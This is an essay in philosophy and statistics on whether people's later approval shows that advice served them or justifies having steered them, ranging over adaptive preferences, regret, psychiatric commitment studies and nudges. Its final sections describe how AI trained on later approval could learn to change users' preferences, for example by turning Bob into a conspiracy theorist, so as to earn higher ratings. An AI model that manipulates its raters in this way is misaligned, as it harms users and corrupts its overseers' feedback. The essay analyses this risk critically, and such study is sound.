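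None of the tests shows a distortion in the listener's case, even though she came to like Bartók only because she had nothing else to play. Her case resembles that of Enoch's kidnapped pianist, except that nobody kidnapped her. The best evidence that she learned something is that she can now do things she couldn't do before, such as follow a theme as it passes between the instruments. We could check this without asking whether she likes the music. But the same change can be partly learning and partly distortion, and after a whole winter of effort she may also have talked herself into some of her enthusiasm.

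The tests conflict most clearly in the case of the prisoner. He has learned a great deal about living in a cell but nothing new about life outside, which he began to disparage when he lost hope of returning to it. His preference is therefore a distortion by the test of hidden causes, and probably by Khader's definition. He passes the test of injustice, but he would fail it if he were innocent, even though his state of mind would be the same. And if he had deliberately trained himself to stop wanting freedom, he would pass the test of hidden causes while being just as content and unwilling to leave.

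Whether the woman with the companion has a distorted preference depends largely on facts the story leaves out. Suppose the companion keeps her talking by sounding hurt whenever she says goodnight. If she takes this for affection, and would lose interest once she knew the company had designed it to keep her online, her preference has a covert explanation. If the company also deceived her about this, it may have wronged her, and she might then fail the test of injustice too. But suppose she knows how the companion works and finds it better company. Then only a judgment about content could count against her, such as that friendship with people is part of a good life. Khader's definition would probably still not apply, because she had good friends nearby when her preference changed. An objective list theorist could think she is making a mistake without thinking anything distorted her preference.

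Barnes's objection also applies to her case. If a critic called her preference adaptive on the ground that nobody could really prefer a chatbot to friends, he would be using his opinion of AI companions to dismiss the testimony of someone who has tried one, when he may not have. He would need other evidence, such as how she copes when she is ill and needs someone to bring her food.

### What a rating leaves out

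A company would have little evidence for applying these tests to Ruth. She gave the move an 8, but a woman who discovered choral singing and one who gave up on going home could both give that score. To test for hidden causes or injustice, the company would need to know how her preference changed. It could check its records to see whether the assistant misled her, but they wouldn't show what her sister said on the phone or when she stopped looking at jobs at home. Enoch warns that a state that wants to intervene in people's choices may have to make morally unacceptable inquiries to find out which description fits a person. A company that read Ruth's private messages to find out why she likes the city would face the same objection.

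A test of content requires less information about a person's history but more agreement about what is good. The company would have to decide whether a better job makes up for seeing less of old friends, and its users would disagree. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khader proposes starting with a vague and minimal idea of flourishing and working out the details with the people concerned. An aid organisation can do this over months of meetings in a village, but a company can't do it by sending a one-question survey to a million users.

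The company could more easily ask Ruth whether she still approves of her preference for the city after considering how she came to have it. Her answer would be more informative than the 8, especially if she mentioned reasons she already had before she moved. But she would be reflecting after a year among people who think ambitious people live in cities, and she may have come to agree with them.

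## What does approval show if the person would have approved either way?

Suppose nothing distorted Ruth's preference for the city. Nobody deceived her, she remembers her old life accurately, and she stands by her preference after considering how she came to have it. Her gladness could still be poor evidence that the assistant gave her good advice, because she might have been just as glad if she had stayed at home.

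The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with an ordinary decision. One evening she can work on a paper or go to a film. She expects that if she works, she will be glad of it the next day, and she concludes that she should work. This looks like good reasoning, but she describes two other cases where the same reasoning leads somewhere more doubtful:

- The parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, can give him a cochlear implant, a device that would let him understand speech and learn to speak. If they don't, he will very likely become a happy deaf adult whose friendships, interests and character owe a lot to his deafness. They will love him as he is and will not wish that he had become someone very different. They conclude that they should not give him the implant.
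- A fourteen-year-old is thinking of conceiving a child. She knows that motherhood would be easier later and that having a child now would make it harder to get a good education. But she would love the child and would never wish that she had waited. She concludes that she should conceive now.

Some reasoning of this kind has an obvious flaw. If a drug would make someone delighted with terrible decisions, her future delight is no reason to take the drug. Harman sets aside such cases, and also those where the later gladness comes from misleading evidence. Stevie's parents would be glad because they correctly understood how deafness had shaped their son, so the flaw in their reasoning needs a different explanation.

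### A preference that becomes reasonable later

Harman suggests that the reasoning relies on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later prefer it, that this later preference will be reasonable, and that she will then be in no worse a position to know the facts or judge what matters.

Some philosophers accept a similar principle about beliefs. If you know that tomorrow, with better information and an equally clear head, you will be 80% confident that it will rain at the weekend, you should be 80% confident today. This treats your future self as an expert about what to believe, and it may seem natural to treat her as an expert about what to want as well.

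Harman argues that the principle fails for desires because a person's attachments can change while her information stays the same. When Stevie is twenty, his parents will love a particular young man shaped partly by deafness, and this love makes it reasonable to prefer the past that produced him. When they decide about the implant, they do not yet love him as that young man, so that love cannot be a reason for them. The fourteen-year-old does not yet have a child to love either. In each case the later preference is reasonable and well informed, but it would be unreasonable at the time of the decision. Beliefs are different because they always aim at the truth, which has not changed in the meantime.

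The mother may be making no mistake about what happened, though one could reply that love has warped her judgment and that she ought to wish she had waited. She can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and that she would have loved another child just as much, and still not wish she had had that child instead. *Retrospection* (Setiya 2016) helps to explain this by defending the principle that it can be rational to respond more strongly to the particular facts that give us reasons than to the fact that such reasons exist. For example, Ruth can say exactly what she values in Marta, a friend she made in the city, but she knows only that she would probably have made some friends if she had stayed at home.

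Attachment to one's own character can have the same effect. Harman imagines joining the Army Reserves in peacetime and becoming tougher and more respectful of authority. She does not value these traits now, but she would come to value them and so be glad she had joined. Ruth may likewise have become more ambitious in the city and be unable to identify with the woman she would have been if she had stayed.

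Wallace, in *Replies*, makes a similar argument about regret, using the case of the young mother, which he traces to Derek Parfit. Wallace says that when we love someone, we tend also to approve of whatever was necessary for that person to exist. The mother therefore cannot regret her decision on balance, even though it was wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams had argued that a successful artist who abandoned his family for his art could be justified afterwards, because he could not fundamentally regret what made his work possible. Wallace replies that being unable to regret a decision does not justify it.

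Jones, in *Regret and Affirmation*, agrees that a lack of regret doesn't show whether a decision was justified, but she doubts that loving someone commits a person to approving of everything that led to them. Ruth could think the move was a mistake without giving Marta grounds to complain that Ruth cared too little about her. Ruth could also regret the move in some respects and not in others. If Jones is right, some of the approval recorded in a survey results from asking people for a single verdict.

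*Can We Intend the Past* objects to Wallace's view that a person looking back takes a stand on what she would do if she could choose again. On the paper's account, affirming the past partly means no longer seeing it as a matter of choice. When Ruth says "I'm glad I went," she might then mean that she has made her peace with the move, without comparing it to staying.

### The disputed premise about deafness

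Harman thinks Stevie's parents should choose the implant because deafness limits a person's life in ways that its distinctive experiences do not outweigh. Many deaf people reject this. Howard (2015) also rejects it in *Transforming Others*, saying we don't have enough reason to believe Stevie's life as a whole would go better with the implant. She adds that many members of the Deaf community object to calling an implant a cure, since it does not make a deaf person hearing.

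Some of Harman's argument works without the premise that deafness is worse. To refute Reflection for Desires with Stevie's case, she needs only the weaker claim that his parents are not required to prefer leaving him deaf. She can also use the case of the fourteen-year-old, whom few people would advise to conceive. But Harman also wants to show that someone can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they should care about, and for this she needs deafness to be worse. The teenager's case can't show it, because her decision was better in one way that matters to her. If she had waited, the child she loves would not have existed.

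Barnes objected to people who dismiss a deaf person's gladness as adaptation. Harman argues only that we cannot infer from this gladness that deafness is no worse than hearing, since the person would have reason to be attached to her life even if it were worse. She does not dismiss the gladness or call it misguided. The same applies to hearing people. Howard points out that if Stevie's parents choose the implant, he will probably be glad of that too, and his gladness would not show that they chose correctly.

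### Comparing both futures

If the fourteen-year-old waits, she will probably have a different child in her twenties and be glad that she waited. Her reasoning would therefore imply that she should both conceive now and wait, so something is wrong with it. Perhaps there is an easy repair, which is to say that future gladness shows only that a choice is reasonable. Then, if she would be glad either way, both choices are reasonable and neither would be a mistake.

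Harman rejects this repair. It would still be unreasonable for the girl to conceive now, because her life will go much better if she waits, and an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see that. So her reasoning is faulty both because she would be glad either way and because she relies on a preference that she will have good reason to hold later but has no good reason to hold now.

A person can be gladder after the worse of two choices, so the strength of her gladness doesn't show which choice was better. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and barely enough money to support them. A fifth child would leave Mary and all four of them considerably worse off. If she has no more children, she will be mildly glad that she was prudent. If she has another, she will love him so much that she can't bear the thought of his not existing. For the same reason, a company can't assume that users who rate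 its advice 10 did better than those who rate it 8.

Howard concludes instead that we should consider the attitudes a person would later have under every relevant option. In Harman's example, being glad to have worked on the paper supports working on it only because she would also regret going to the film. Suppose she had to choose between the paper and an evening with an old friend. She might be glad of whichever she chose, even if neither option led her to love someone new or changed her character. Her gladness about the paper would then not show that it was the better choice.

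Howard also discusses an old circus clown who said on television that he blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The father could have predicted this gratitude, but he could also have predicted that a son with unbroken legs would be glad to have been left alone. The clown might be glad only because he made the best of the few options his injuries left him, a doubt that doesn't arise for the uninjured son. Comparing the two futures therefore favours leaving the boy's legs alone. Howard thinks the comparison is inconclusive for Stevie, because he could reasonably be glad either way. She infers only that his parents must decide on other grounds, not that both options are equally good.

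If a person would be glad of one option and would regret the other, Howard thinks this can justify choosing the first. Harman leaves even this open, because there might be reasonable aversions that lead someone to regret a better outcome, just as attachment can make it reasonable to be glad of a worse one. She has no convincing example, and it is hard to think of one, so Howard's comparison seems a good guide in most cases. But the comparison is hard for the company to make, because Ruth has lived only one of her two possible years.

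### How much one answer tells us

The company could compare, across its users, how often people approve after a move that served them and after one that did not. Suppose that 200 people move on the assistant's advice, that the move serves half of them, and that 90% of those it served and 80% of the others later approve. Then 170 people approve, 90 of whom were served by the move. If the company knows only that Ruth is one of the 200, it should put the chance that the move served her at 50%. Her approval raises that chance to 90 in 170, or about 53%.

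If Ruth disapproves, she is one of 30 people who do, and the move did not serve 20 of them. The chance that it did not serve her rises from 50% to about 67%.

We can get the same results from the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common an answer is in one group than in the other. We multiply the odds we started with by this ratio. For approval it is 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, so even odds become 9 to 8 that the move served Ruth. For disapproval it is 0.2 ÷ 0.1 = 2, so even odds become 2 to 1 that it did not. The company may be pleased that 90% of well-served people approve, but this alone says nothing about what an approval is worth. The false approval rate matters just as much:

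| False approval rate | Chance that the move served someone who approves | Chance that it did not serve someone who disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 53% | 67% |
| 30% | 75% | 88% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% |

(These figures all assume that 90% of well-served people approve and that the odds start even.)

In the top row, the company learns nothing from Ruth's answer, as we should expect if everyone would give the same answer however the move turned out. The 80% row could describe a population in which 80% of people approve of whatever happens, 10% disapprove of whatever happens, and only 10% give an answer that depends on whether the move served them. If Ruth would have been equally glad to stay, she would belong to the 80%, because she would approve whether she got the better option or the worse one. Only 10 of the 170 approvals come from people whose answer depended on the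 outcome, compared with 10 of the 30 disapprovals.

The arithmetic also bears on a disagreement between Harman and Howard. Harman thinks future gladness is usually a good reason to believe we should do something, unless we know of a defeater such as attachment. Howard thinks gladness alone is no reason, and that anyone who relies on it must first show what it indicates. She seems to go too far, because approval is some evidence if ill-served people approve even slightly less often than well-served people. But she is right that we can't tell from the approval alone how strong that evidence is. It is very weak when the false approval rate is 80%, and we can't learn how common false approval is from Harman's list of defeaters.

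### When regret is better evidence

In the example, disapproval is better evidence than approval because it is rarer. When well-served people approve more often than ill-served people, disapproval has the larger likelihood ratio whenever the two approval rates add up to more than 100%. If only 20% of well-served people and 10% of ill-served people approved, the rates would add up to 30% and approval would be the better evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2 compared with 1.125 for disapproval.

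We have some reason to expect people to approve of a move like Ruth's more often than they regret it. Attachment, habit and the wish to have chosen well would all make her more likely to approve, even if the move was not good for her. Someone who regrets moving has usually felt some of these influences too, and has still concluded that she should have stayed.

But regret, like approval, can be uninformative because the person would have felt it either way. Howard mentions Milo, the boy in the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*, who longs to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out. His regret on a school day does not show that he should have stayed at home. Other people idealise whatever they gave up. If 30% of people regretted moving whether or not it had served them, the company could not learn from a person's regret whether the move had served that person, even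 though regret would still be the rarer answer.

Strong evidence against a conclusion can also leave it more likely than not. Suppose the company has good reason to think its advice serves 85% of the people who follow it. If 90% of the people it serves approve, and 80% of the others do, Ruth's disapproval would raise the chance that the advice did not serve her from 15% to about 26%. The company should look into her case, but the move would still probably have served her.

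The company could also learn more from an approval by asking for the reasons behind it. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that attachment distorts only some of what people say about the value of their lives. A mother may say that her life is better for having had a child simply because she can't wish the child away. Harman would put more trust in a mother who says that her gladness proves nothing, but that she has weighed what she gained against what she gave up and thinks she chose well.

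To see how much this could help, suppose that 40% of well-served people and 20% of ill-served people approve and, like the second mother, give a real comparison as their reason. Another 50% and 60%, respectively, approve but mention only people or traits they could not wish away. The overall approval rates are still 90% and 80%. If the chance that someone was well served starts at 50%, an approval with a real comparison raises it to 67%, while one that mentions only attachments lowers it to about 45%. These percentages are invented, and people who have talked themselves into approving may also give thoughtful comparisons.

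### Why more raters do not solve the problem

So far the company has known both approval rates. In practice it sees only the overall rate, which mixes them. Let q be the share of users whom the advice served, a the approval rate among those users, and b the false approval rate. The overall approval rate A is then:

A = qa + (1 − q)b

Suppose that A is 85% and the company somehow knows that a is 90%. Here are two ways in which 1,000 users could produce that result:

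| | If b is 80% | If b is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Well-served users | 500 | About 917 |
| Well-served users who approve | 450 | About 825 |
| Ill-served users | 500 | About 83 |
| Ill-served users who approve | 400 | About 25 |
| All users who approve | 850 | 850 |

The advice failed half of the users in one column and about 8% in the other, but the company would see 850 approvals in either case. Statisticians call this an identification problem because different values of the unknown quantities predict the same data, so no one can tell from the data which values are correct.

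A bigger survey would only make the company's estimate of A, the roughly 85% of users who approve, more precise. The margin of error would be about 2 percentage points with 1,000 randomly chosen users and less than a tenth of a point with a million. But as long as b could be anything from 0% to 85%, the share of well-served users could be anything from 94% down to 0%. If the company did not know a either, that share could be anything from 0% to 100%.

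Rearranging the equation gives q = (A − b) ÷ (a − b). A rough estimate of b may not be enough, because when a and b are close, the company divides by a small number, and a small error in b can cause a large error in q. With A at 85%, a at 90% and b at 80%, q is 50%. If b were 78%, q would be about 58%, and if b were 82%, q would be about 38%.

If the company compares two versions of the assistant, the one with more approval may not give better advice. Suppose approval is 85% for the old version and 88% for the new one. If a and b have stayed at 90% and 80%, the share of well-served users has risen from 50% to 80%. But the share may still be 50%, with b having risen from 80% to 86% because the new version is better at making people feel settled. The comparison is reliable only if both versions have the same approval rates among well-served users and among ill-served users, and the company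 can't tell from the approval figures whether they do.

The values of q, a and b also depend on which theory of well-being the company uses to decide whom its advice served. Whichever theory it uses, it can estimate the false approval rate only if, for at least some users, it has evidence independent of their approval about whether the advice served them.

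## Can later thanks justify having steered someone?

People use later approval to justify what they did to someone, as well as to judge whether it was good for that person. Suppose the assistant had pushed Ruth towards the job by not mentioning the high rents, and the company defended this by saying that she is now glad she went. Parents, doctors and governments have long made similar defences.

### Consent after the fact

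In an example from John Stuart Mill, an officer sees a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, has no time to warn him, and seizes him. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, calls an act paternalistic if it coercively interferes with someone mainly to protect or promote their welfare. She bases the justification of such acts on the person's actual consent, which may come before or after the interference. The man at the bridge, for example, might say afterwards that he has no complaint. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin had earlier described a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will later see that they were wise.

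Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, thinks the idea is sound but that people confuse consent with gratitude. If a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it, you can be glad that he threw it and still demand that he pay for it. For Chwang, consenting to something means not minding it, or giving up any claim to compensation, and people can do this without being glad. When a graduate student cited his draft and asked permission afterwards, he said that he did not mind, although he'd had no wish to be cited. By this standard, Ruth's gladness does not give the company her consent, because she might be delighted with the city and still be furious about the rents.

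An intervention can also produce the consent that is supposed to justify it. Chwang imagines a mad scientist who brainwashes passers-by into consenting to what he does to them. He first replies that their opinion before the brainwashing should count for more. This doesn't help with children raised in a cult, who had no earlier opinion. Ordinary parents also instil the values by which their children later judge them. So he says we must look at how the consent came about. Brainwashing bypasses a person's reasoning, whereas the man at the bridge can still think for himself about whether he minds. Chwang does not say in general which causes are acceptable.

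He adds that consent given in advance has the same weakness, since the scientist could brainwash someone today into agreeing to an operation tomorrow. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects later consent in principle. In practice, though, someone who needs consent in advance has to stop if the answer is no, while someone who relies on later consent has already acted, has a reason to influence the person's answer, and may still be able to.

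The officer also has to act before he knows what the man will say. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* holds that the interference was justified even if the man later condemns it, as long as the officer did not know he would object. Seizing him again after that would be wrong. On this view, a reasonable guess about the man's reaction is enough. Researchers have later checked how often such guesses about psychiatric patients were right.

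### The "thank you" theory

In 1975 the psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed a "thank you" theory of civil commitment, which is compulsory admission to a psychiatric hospital. Acute illness can lead a person to refuse treatment that she would otherwise want, and after recovering she may thank the doctors who overruled her. Stone's own test was whether a hypothetical reasonable person who was this ill would give up some freedom in this particular hospital for treatment with its usual results. But the theory also suggests that real patients will be thankful once they recover.

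Beck and Golowka (1988), in *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's "thank you" theory*, interviewed 104 patients at a state hospital, and 60 of them again at discharge. Nearly two thirds of the 60 were involuntary patients who had at first doubted the value of being there. Roughly two in five of these (15) came to see their stay as helpful. Patients who did well were more likely to be interviewed again, so the true share may have been lower.

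Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed 433 patients within two days of admission, about a third of whom had been admitted involuntarily. They interviewed about 270 of them again a few weeks after discharge. Of 64 patients who had said at admission they did not need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) later said they had needed it. Only 5% of those who had first said they needed it changed their minds.

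The 52% figure overstates the support for the theory because it includes patients who entered voluntarily despite their doubts. Among involuntary patients who had denied needing hospital care, 61% still denied it.

The researchers considered whether those who changed their minds were simply in a better mood. A better mood should have made them view the whole admission more favourably, but patients on average rated it as just as coercive as they had at the time, and no fairer. This is good evidence against a general effect of mood. It doesn't rule out a narrower influence, such as weeks of hearing from doctors and relatives that they were ill, which could change patients' answers about whether they had needed treatment without changing how they remembered the coercion. The same ratings also suggest that "thank-you theory" is the wrong name for Stone's theory, since Gardner and colleagues found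 little sign that coerced patients were grateful, even when they had decided that they needed treatment.

The largest study, *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months* (Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, 2010), covered 11 European countries. Involuntary patients rated from 0 to 10 how right it was that they were admitted. If scores above 5 count as approval, 55% approved one month after admission and 63% after three months. At three months, approval ranged from 46% to 86% across countries, and differences in patients' diagnoses, symptoms and social circumstances did not explain the range. If patients approved simply because they had recovered, we would not expect the country to matter so much. The researchers suggest that laws, clinical practice or a national tendency to give favourable answers could be responsible.

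Many patients' views were also missing. The researchers interviewed 2,326 people in the first week, about half of those eligible, and 1,613 of them again at three months, when roughly 1,016 approved. The share of all eligible patients who approved could therefore be anywhere from about 22%, if everyone missing disapproved, to about 87%, if everyone missing approved. Neither extreme is likely, and the patients interviewed only in the first week resembled the others in age, sex and diagnosis. But someone who is still angry about her admission may be less willing to discuss it with a researcher.

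Approval may also fade. Priebe and colleagues report that half the patients at 20 English hospitals approved after three months. Researchers in England interviewed 396 involuntary patients a year after admission, and only 40% approved. These were not exactly the same patients, so we can't be sure that anyone changed her mind. The philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff asked what happens to the justification if a person who came to approve later regrets it. Chwang replies that people also waver before an intervention, and that a calm and sober opinion may count for more than a recent one.

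The best evidence for the theory comes from a London hospital where researchers assessed patients' mental capacity, meaning their ability to understand and weigh up a treatment decision. Of 115 patients who lacked capacity at admission, they interviewed 94 again after a month, or at discharge if that came sooner. Of the 35 who had regained capacity, 29 (83%) said that doctors had made the right decisions for them. Of the 49 others who could answer, 20 (41%) said so. The patients best able to judge therefore approved more often. However, capacity depends partly on recognizing that one is ill, so a patient who still denied her illness was less likely to pass the assessment. Also, 14 of the 35 had not been under compulsion.

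A patient who says her admission was right could mean that she needed it, that she is glad it happened, or that the doctors were right to force her. Katsakou and colleagues found patients who believed that they had needed urgent treatment and that hospital had prevented further harm, but who thought a shorter voluntary stay or less coercive care at home might have been enough. Such a patient could reasonably give a score of 7, and a hospital that used her score to defend its use of force would be misreading it.

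The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Gardner and colleagues quote, makes the more modest claim that later approval may show doctors were right not to give the earlier refusal too much weight, though it does not cancel that refusal. This seems a fair way to use the studies when deciding how to treat future patients. The studies would be more useful with a comparison group, because they followed only people who went into hospital, and patients whom doctors had allowed to refuse might have been just as glad.

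### Better off, as judged by themselves

Governments and employers usually steer people more gently. A nudge presents options in a way that influences people's choices without taking any option away, for example by enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein say they aim to make people better off, "as judged by themselves".

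Many nudges clearly meet this standard. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, describes Luke, who forgets his heart medicine and is glad when his doctor texts him reminders, and Ted, who couldn't quit smoking until frightening pictures on the packets helped him. Both wanted these results beforehand. Jonathan's case is less straightforward. He liked making phone calls while driving until vivid warnings changed his mind, and now he can't imagine why anyone does it. He approves of the nudge now but might not have approved in advance, so applying the standard requires deciding which judgment counts.

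In another of Sunstein's examples, an employee called Mary has no settled view about health insurance. If she is in the cheap Bronze plan by default, she prefers Bronze. If she is in the Gold plan, which costs more and covers more, she prefers Gold. Suppose that 1,000 people work for her employer and that most of them are like her:

| Employees | Approve of a Bronze default? | Approve of a Gold default? |
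|---|---|---|
| 100 who want Bronze regardless | Yes | No |
| 200 who want Gold regardless | No | Yes |
| 700 who come to prefer the plan they have | Yes | Yes |
| Total who approve | 800 | 900 |

If the employer makes Bronze the default, 80% of employees will say that they are better off than they would have been with Gold. If it makes Gold the default, 90% will say that they are better off than they would have been with Bronze. Either default would win a majority, and if we took everyone at their word, the same 700 people would be better off with each plan than with the other. Gold's higher approval comes entirely from the 300 people with firm opinions, who can switch plans anyway, so it doesn't show which plan is better for the other 700. Asking everyone in advance would not help, because those 700 have no preference yet.

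The economist Robert Sugden had already questioned whose judgment the standard uses. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles* (2016), he argued that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings. In the first, a nudge helps people like Ted do what they already want but can't manage. This respects their judgment but covers far fewer cases than Thaler and Sunstein have in mind. In the second, what counts is how the person would judge the nudge if she had full information and no psychological biases. This covers many more cases, but the planner has to work out what she would want under those conditions, and may end up overruling what she actually wants.

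Sugden also doubts that everyone has stable preferences that correcting their mistakes would reveal. Sunstein's own example of Gretchen supports Sugden. She likes both rich meals and salads, and eats whichever her cafeteria displays prominently. She makes no mistakes about food, so correcting mistakes could not reveal which she really prefers.

Sunstein's alternative is to ask what people think after the nudge. His example is Thomas, who is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. Thomas will agree with his doctor's advice for or against the operation if the doctor emphasises what he could lose by not following it. Sunstein supposes that Thomas will be content either way. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, replies that Thomas might visit a website just before the operation, read about the risks, and wish he had chosen differently. Because his judgment depends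 on how someone presents the options, we can't use it to decide how to present them.

Thomas and Mary pose different problems for a planner who waits to hear what they think. Mary will approve of whichever plan she has, while Thomas's answer could depend on what he read that morning. Ruth might be like either of them. She could have settled into a lasting preference for the city, or her feelings about the move could change from week to week with how work is going and whether her sister is ill.

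Sunstein admits that the standard can't be used to choose between Mary's plans. One of his answers is to investigate people's welfare directly. The employer could compare premiums, medical bills and how much people worry about money under each plan. This would settle the matter if one plan were better in every respect. But suppose Gold costs the typical employee $600 a year more than it saves her, and protects her from a rare bill of $10,000. Someone has to decide what that protection is worth, and Mary's opinion depends on the plan she has.

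Sunstein accepts that this kind of steering is paternalistic. He compares the mild paternalism he favours to a satellite navigation device, which can find the route better than the driver can but lets her choose the destination. The comparison fits Luke, who wanted to take his medicine, better than it fits Mary, because she hasn't decided how much security she wants, and that is part of her goal.

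The employer could also look at what well-informed people choose when they must pick a plan themselves. If 80% of them picked Gold, that would be evidence in Gold's favor that didn't come from the default. This is probably Sunstein's most useful suggestion, but people who are willing to study insurance may be more cautious than Mary, or expect larger medical bills, so the employer would need to find choosers who resemble her. The order in which it listed the plans could also sway them, as the display swayed Gretchen.

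Sunstein's remaining answer is that the standard still rules out some nudges. If Gretchen had disliked the salads, the new display would have failed. But the standard protects people less from powerful nudges than from clumsy ones, because any nudge that makes people like the result will pass. Sunstein recognises the danger and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has learned to love Big Brother. An AI system that could change what its users want could meet the standard in the same way.

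The problem is harder still for what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences. Such an experience teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and changes things like her core preferences and goals (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Transformative Experience*). Falling in love for the first time is an example, and becoming a parent often is too. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the standard gives no single answer here, because people might be happy with their choice either way. They think looking at welfare directly may resolve this, despite serious questions about whether the different goods can be compared.

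Informed people's choices are a less useful guide to parenthood than to insurance. People without children don't know what being a parent would be like for them, and parents may prefer parenthood because they have become parents. A government could therefore expect many people to be grateful whether it had persuaded them to have children or not to have them.

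## What does an AI system learn when it is rewarded for later approval?

Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earns a high score, or reward, more common. If the reward is Ruth's rating after a year in the city, training will make the assistant more likely to give whatever advice leads people to approve a year later. That can be good advice, but it can also be advice that leaves people attached to what they got or no longer wanting what they gave up, and the ratings don't show which it was.

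How much this matters depends on how far the assistant can change the person who gives the rating. Hindsight feedback works best when the assistant can affect what someone knows but not what she wants.

### Simulated hindsight

The shopping study by Liang and colleagues, in which hindsight training led to far fewer regretted purchases, is good evidence for hindsight feedback. But nobody had to live with a television to produce the training data. The researchers simulated the outcomes in four steps:

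1. A language model plays a customer with a fixed requirement, such as 8K resolution, who questions the chatbots of two shops.
2. The simulated customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A language model acting as a "world model" supplies the consequences, such as whether the television has 8K resolution.
4. The simulated customer, who now knows the consequences, says which shop's service was more satisfactory.

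They collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training on shopping advice, and another 10,000 each for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

The third step is crucial because the customer no longer relies on a forecast that the chatbot can influence. The developer can keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so the chatbot's claims don't alter the simulated television. A false claim about the resolution can still produce a sale, but the customer then discovers the truth and gives the chatbot a lower rating. The world model may make mistakes, but the chatbot can't gain by causing them.

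During training on immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose but the quality of their decisions fell, whereas both rose during training with simulated hindsight. The human participants who used the hindsight-trained chatbot also made better decisions, averaging a score of 0.43 compared with −0.16 for the other group. These scores are more convincing than the ratings because they do not depend on whether the participant was pleased.

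### Missing information or adaptation?

The study provides almost no evidence about adaptation. The shoppers had almost no time to adapt, since the median participant finished in 4 minutes and 54 seconds. The researchers had also assigned the requirement, so nobody had a long-held wish for an 8K television to give up, and the chatbot answered from a set of prepared replies. Some participants might have defended their purchase because they had just made it, but this would have raised the later ratings, and the ratings for the misleading chatbot fell.

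The theory behind the method also leaves out adaptation, since Liang and colleagues represent what a user wants by a parameter that stays fixed. They prove that the further ahead an evaluator can see, the closer her comparisons come to those of someone who sees every consequence. Suppose that each month counts for 0.9 times as much as the month before, and that the best and worst possible months differ by one point. The consequences still unseen N months after the first could then change the total by at most 0.9^(N+1) ÷ 0.1 points, which is 9 points at the start, about 2.5 after a year and 0.7 after two years.

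This argument implies that the company should wait as long as it can before asking Ruth, but the proof applies to her only if she still judges by the standards she had when she asked for advice.

A simulation could in principle give Ruth the information without the time to adapt. Before she decides, the assistant could show her a realistic account of the coming year, including the rent, the manager and the evenings alone, and ask her to judge it by her present preferences. The simulated shoppers do roughly this, because the prompt repeats their requirement when it asks for their verdict. It would be harder for Ruth, because reading about loneliness is different from being lonely, and a year in a new city has many more consequences than a purchase.

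### A model in which the person changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption of fixed preferences. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning, in which a system repeatedly takes an action, the world changes, and the system receives a reward. They then let the person who supplies the reward change too. Their model has five parts:

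- S is the set of possible states of the world. A state s might record where Ruth lives and works.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states she could be in. A cognitive state θ covers everything about her that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the system, such as recommending the job or saying nothing.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world will next be in state s′ and the person in cognitive state θ′, given the present states s and θ and the system's action a. This is where influence enters the model.
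- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that the person assigns to a step when she is in cognitive state θ.

She can use the last of these to judge steps that happened while she was in a different cognitive state. Ruth in December can judge the advice she got in January, and in January she could have judged what she expected to be doing in December. If the two disagree, the developer has to decide whose judgment counts. Three simple choices, for a history of H steps, are:

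- Initial reward, Σ R_θ₀(s, a, s′): the person as she was at the start judges every step.
- Real-time reward, Σ R_θₜ(s, a, s′): the person judges each step as she is when it happens.
- Final reward, Σ R_θ_H(s, a, s′): the person as she is at the end judges every step.

If θ never changes, all three sums are equal, so the question does not arise for the shoppers. Ruth's rating after a year is closest to final reward, because she looks back over the whole episode and judges it by the preferences she has by then.

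The model does not separate preferences from beliefs, because existing methods of learning from human feedback don't either. A change in θ could mean that Ruth learned something about the city, or that she gave up on going home.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his original state of mind. The original Bob never wants to see them, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, but the influenced Bob always wants to see them.

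The original Bob values each exposure at −100, and the influenced Bob values it at +100. A step in which the system does nothing is worth +10 to the original Bob and −100 to the influenced Bob. Suppose that Bob starts in his original state and the system acts three times:

| What the system does | Initial reward | Real-time reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows conspiracy theories at every step | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 100 + 100 + 100 = +300 |
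| Does nothing at every step | +30 | +30 | +30 |

By Bob's initial judgment, the system has done him great harm. In real time, he dislikes the first exposure and enjoys the next two. At the end, he approves of all three, even the one he disliked. A system trained on initial reward would leave Bob alone, but training on real-time or final reward would favour turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

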